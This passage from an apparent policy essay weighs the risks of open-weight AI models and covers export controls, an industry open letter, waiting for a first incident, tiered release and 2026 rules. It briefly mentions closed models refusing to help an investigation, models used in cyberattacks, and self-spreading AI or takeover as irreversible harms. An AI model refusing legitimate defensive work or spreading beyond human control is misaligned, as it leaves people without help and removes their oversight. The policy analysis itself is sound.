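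Takedowns by hosting sites mainly stop casual users, so they could considerably reduce N for misuse by people who depend on a few ready-made models without safeguards. Sites and cloud companies could also check who their customers are and watch for abuse. But people who upload altered versions of a model don't reliably keep the original developer's restrictions on use, so a site can't assume that an altered version has the same terms.

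### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Once a developer publishes the weights, a government has no practical way to keep them inside a country.

The June order to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, which it could do because it ran them itself. Open-weight models, by contrast, have not faced such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication, according to Tech Policy Press'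 *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Governments can act earlier by limiting access to the chips that developers need for training. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to stop these companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the US sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American-owned buyers in these countries.

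Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so the rule might reduce or delay new releases. This would be a side effect, since the rule applies equally to companies that keep their weights private. The rule does not affect weights that are already public.

Chip controls may become less effective even at slowing developers down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market, and concludes that people will get around any single control. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training. A control that some developers evade can still prevent many harms that add up, but it helps much less against a harm that need happen only once if those developers are also the most likely to publish a dangerous model.

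Export controls also have drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that they can buy time but can't determine who leads in AI when people worldwide adapt and improve published models. Just Security has also published a proposal to choose how to release each model according to its risks, instead of trying to keep public information from particular groups. That approach would at least address domestic criminals, whom export controls don't affect.

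### The industry letter and its critics

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) makes the industry's case for publishing weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It adds that closed models are not automatically safe, because criminals can steal or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If society depends on a few such models, one failure can affect everyone.

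Events in the summer of 2026 support much of this. Closed models attacked Hugging Face, and an open-weight model helped the company investigate after closed ones refused. The government's June order cut off all users of two leading models at once. It could not have cut off a company running downloaded weights on its own computers in this way. The signatories do have a commercial interest, since many sell computing power or build products on open models.

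The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* replies that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, while the developer of a closed model can block new tricks as it discovers them. It also argues that attackers generally have the advantage. If someone released a deadly pathogen, AI could help scientists design a vaccine, but many people would die before one was ready.

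That objection is strongest for biology, where defences are slowest. It is weaker for well-maintained software, since Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox with a model that attackers didn't yet have. But this example also counts against part of the industry's case, because Mozilla benefited from early access to a closed model. Defenders may need access to capable models without everyone else having it.

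The two positions partly overlap. The Center for AI Safety notes that the letter doesn't ask for every model to be open, and Anthropic, which didn't sign, has said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. It is harder to decide what to do about models that have them. Microsoft and the other signatories want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for harms that accumulate case by case, because early cases can guide rules that prevent later ones. But if a harm is irreversible, rules that wait for it to be demonstrated would come too late to prevent or undo it.

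### Waiting for a first serious incident

In the Astral Codex Ten post discussed earlier, Scott Alexander favors a similar policy for a different reason. He expects open weights to become unsustainable, but thinks campaigners would waste their influence by demanding a ban now, before any disaster has made the public willing to accept one. He would save that influence for dangers where waiting for the first warning would mean acting too late.

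He also credits open weights with letting people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms. If defenders unexpectedly contain the misuse, a ban would have given up that benefit unnecessarily. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma more generally, saying that governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

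Alexander's case is strongest for hacking, where minor incidents vastly outnumber catastrophes. If incidents arrive in random order and 99 are minor for every catastrophe, the chance that the first is a catastrophe is 1%. With four minor incidents per catastrophe, it is 20%. His case is weaker for bioterrorism. Classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person, but an attack with a contagious virus might not be preceded by a milder one.

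Even if the first incident is minor, a ban imposed after it leaves already published models available. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first incident is a catastrophe, and that existing models would still cause an expected 0.05 catastrophes after a ban. The total chance of a catastrophe is then about 5.8%, and more than four fifths of it comes from models that remain available after the ban. A policy of waiting for an incident therefore needs either a limit on what developers may publish before then or strong defences against the models they have already published.

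Alexander's prediction also depends on governments noticing the warning and reacting to it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October, shortly after someone used a DeepSeek model to attack South Korean banks, the US had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. This shows that a serious incident doesn't always lead to a quick ban, but it is weak evidence against Alexander's prediction, because the attack was recent, in another country and much smaller than the disasters he has in mind.

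Waiting fails for irreversible harms even if governments react perfectly. This applies to the takeover by superintelligent AI that Alexander excludes, and also to a self-sustaining AI population if people could not remove it once it had spread. A government that chose to wait could decide in advance which test results would end the wait, such as repeated copying across ordinary networks, so that it wouldn't need a real outbreak as a warning.

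### Releasing models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a middle course in which developers open a model further as they demonstrate that it is safe enough, while governments invest in defences. The think tank warns that the lack of a widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. This is a slight overstatement, since the lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against a high p, though it is much weaker evidence about new models with greater abilities.

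Under this proposal, national AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer might present a safety case, which combines a precise claim about a model with evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the model can't help novices make a dangerous virus, even after further training. Assessors could then challenge each part of the argument instead of relying on one overall score.

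Tse and colleagues suggest how such tiers might look:

| Assessed risk | Proposed decision |
|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable, even after people alter the model | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects |
| Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, or give access only to approved users |
| Unacceptable | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

They advise a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because many precautions stop working after publication. The limit also depends on society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be safe enough once hospitals have updated their software. A developer can end a delay but cannot undo a release, so it has good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, though waiting also postpones the benefits.

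Different developers could still put the same model in different tiers. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Anthropic, which judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an open-weight model that scored higher on general tests. The open model may have been less dangerous, since general tests don't measure weapons risk directly, but no common standard required anyone to check.

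Tiers also don't limit total risk by themselves. If the standard for full release allowed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model, 100 models that only just met it would carry a combined chance of about 9.5%. The institutes would have to tighten the standard as more models used up the risk budget, or reserve full release for models with a risk far below 0.1%.

Some safety requirements would rule out open release. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma discuss a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers to maintain control they lose when they publish weights. They argue that policymakers should consider each part of an AI system separately, because a developer can open some parts, such as its training data or code, without opening the weights. Outsiders could then check some of the developer's claims, but they couldn't run or retrain the model.

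### Rules in late 2026

The US has moved towards government testing of closed models while leaving American open-weight models out. In August 2026, the White House gave AI companies a framework for voluntary reviews before release that exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the reviews covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open models might be included later if their abilities jumped. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

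The exemption is hard to justify on the basis of risk. If a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous abilities, the government has more reason to test the open one before release, because its developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

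Other American proposals are unsettled. Officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would improve the poor counts of copies in use, but it would not restrict the models. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of covered systems to be able to shut them down completely. If it covered open-weight models, no developer could comply after publishing the weights.

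Any American licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that lawmakers should include free speech protections either way.

The EU's rules do cover the most capable open models. Tse and colleagues explain that under the AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice, developers of open models that pose a "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become responsible for the new version. Testing an open model before release is practical, but tracking incidents is much harder because the developer can't see how people use their copies.

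China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. This guidance depends heavily on users choosing to follow it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently also considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could reduce the number of new models far more than an American rule could, because they would apply directly to many of the leading open developers.

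None of these measures appears to set a limit on the combined risk from all open releases. A hundred models could each meet their requirements while the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe rises well above 1%.
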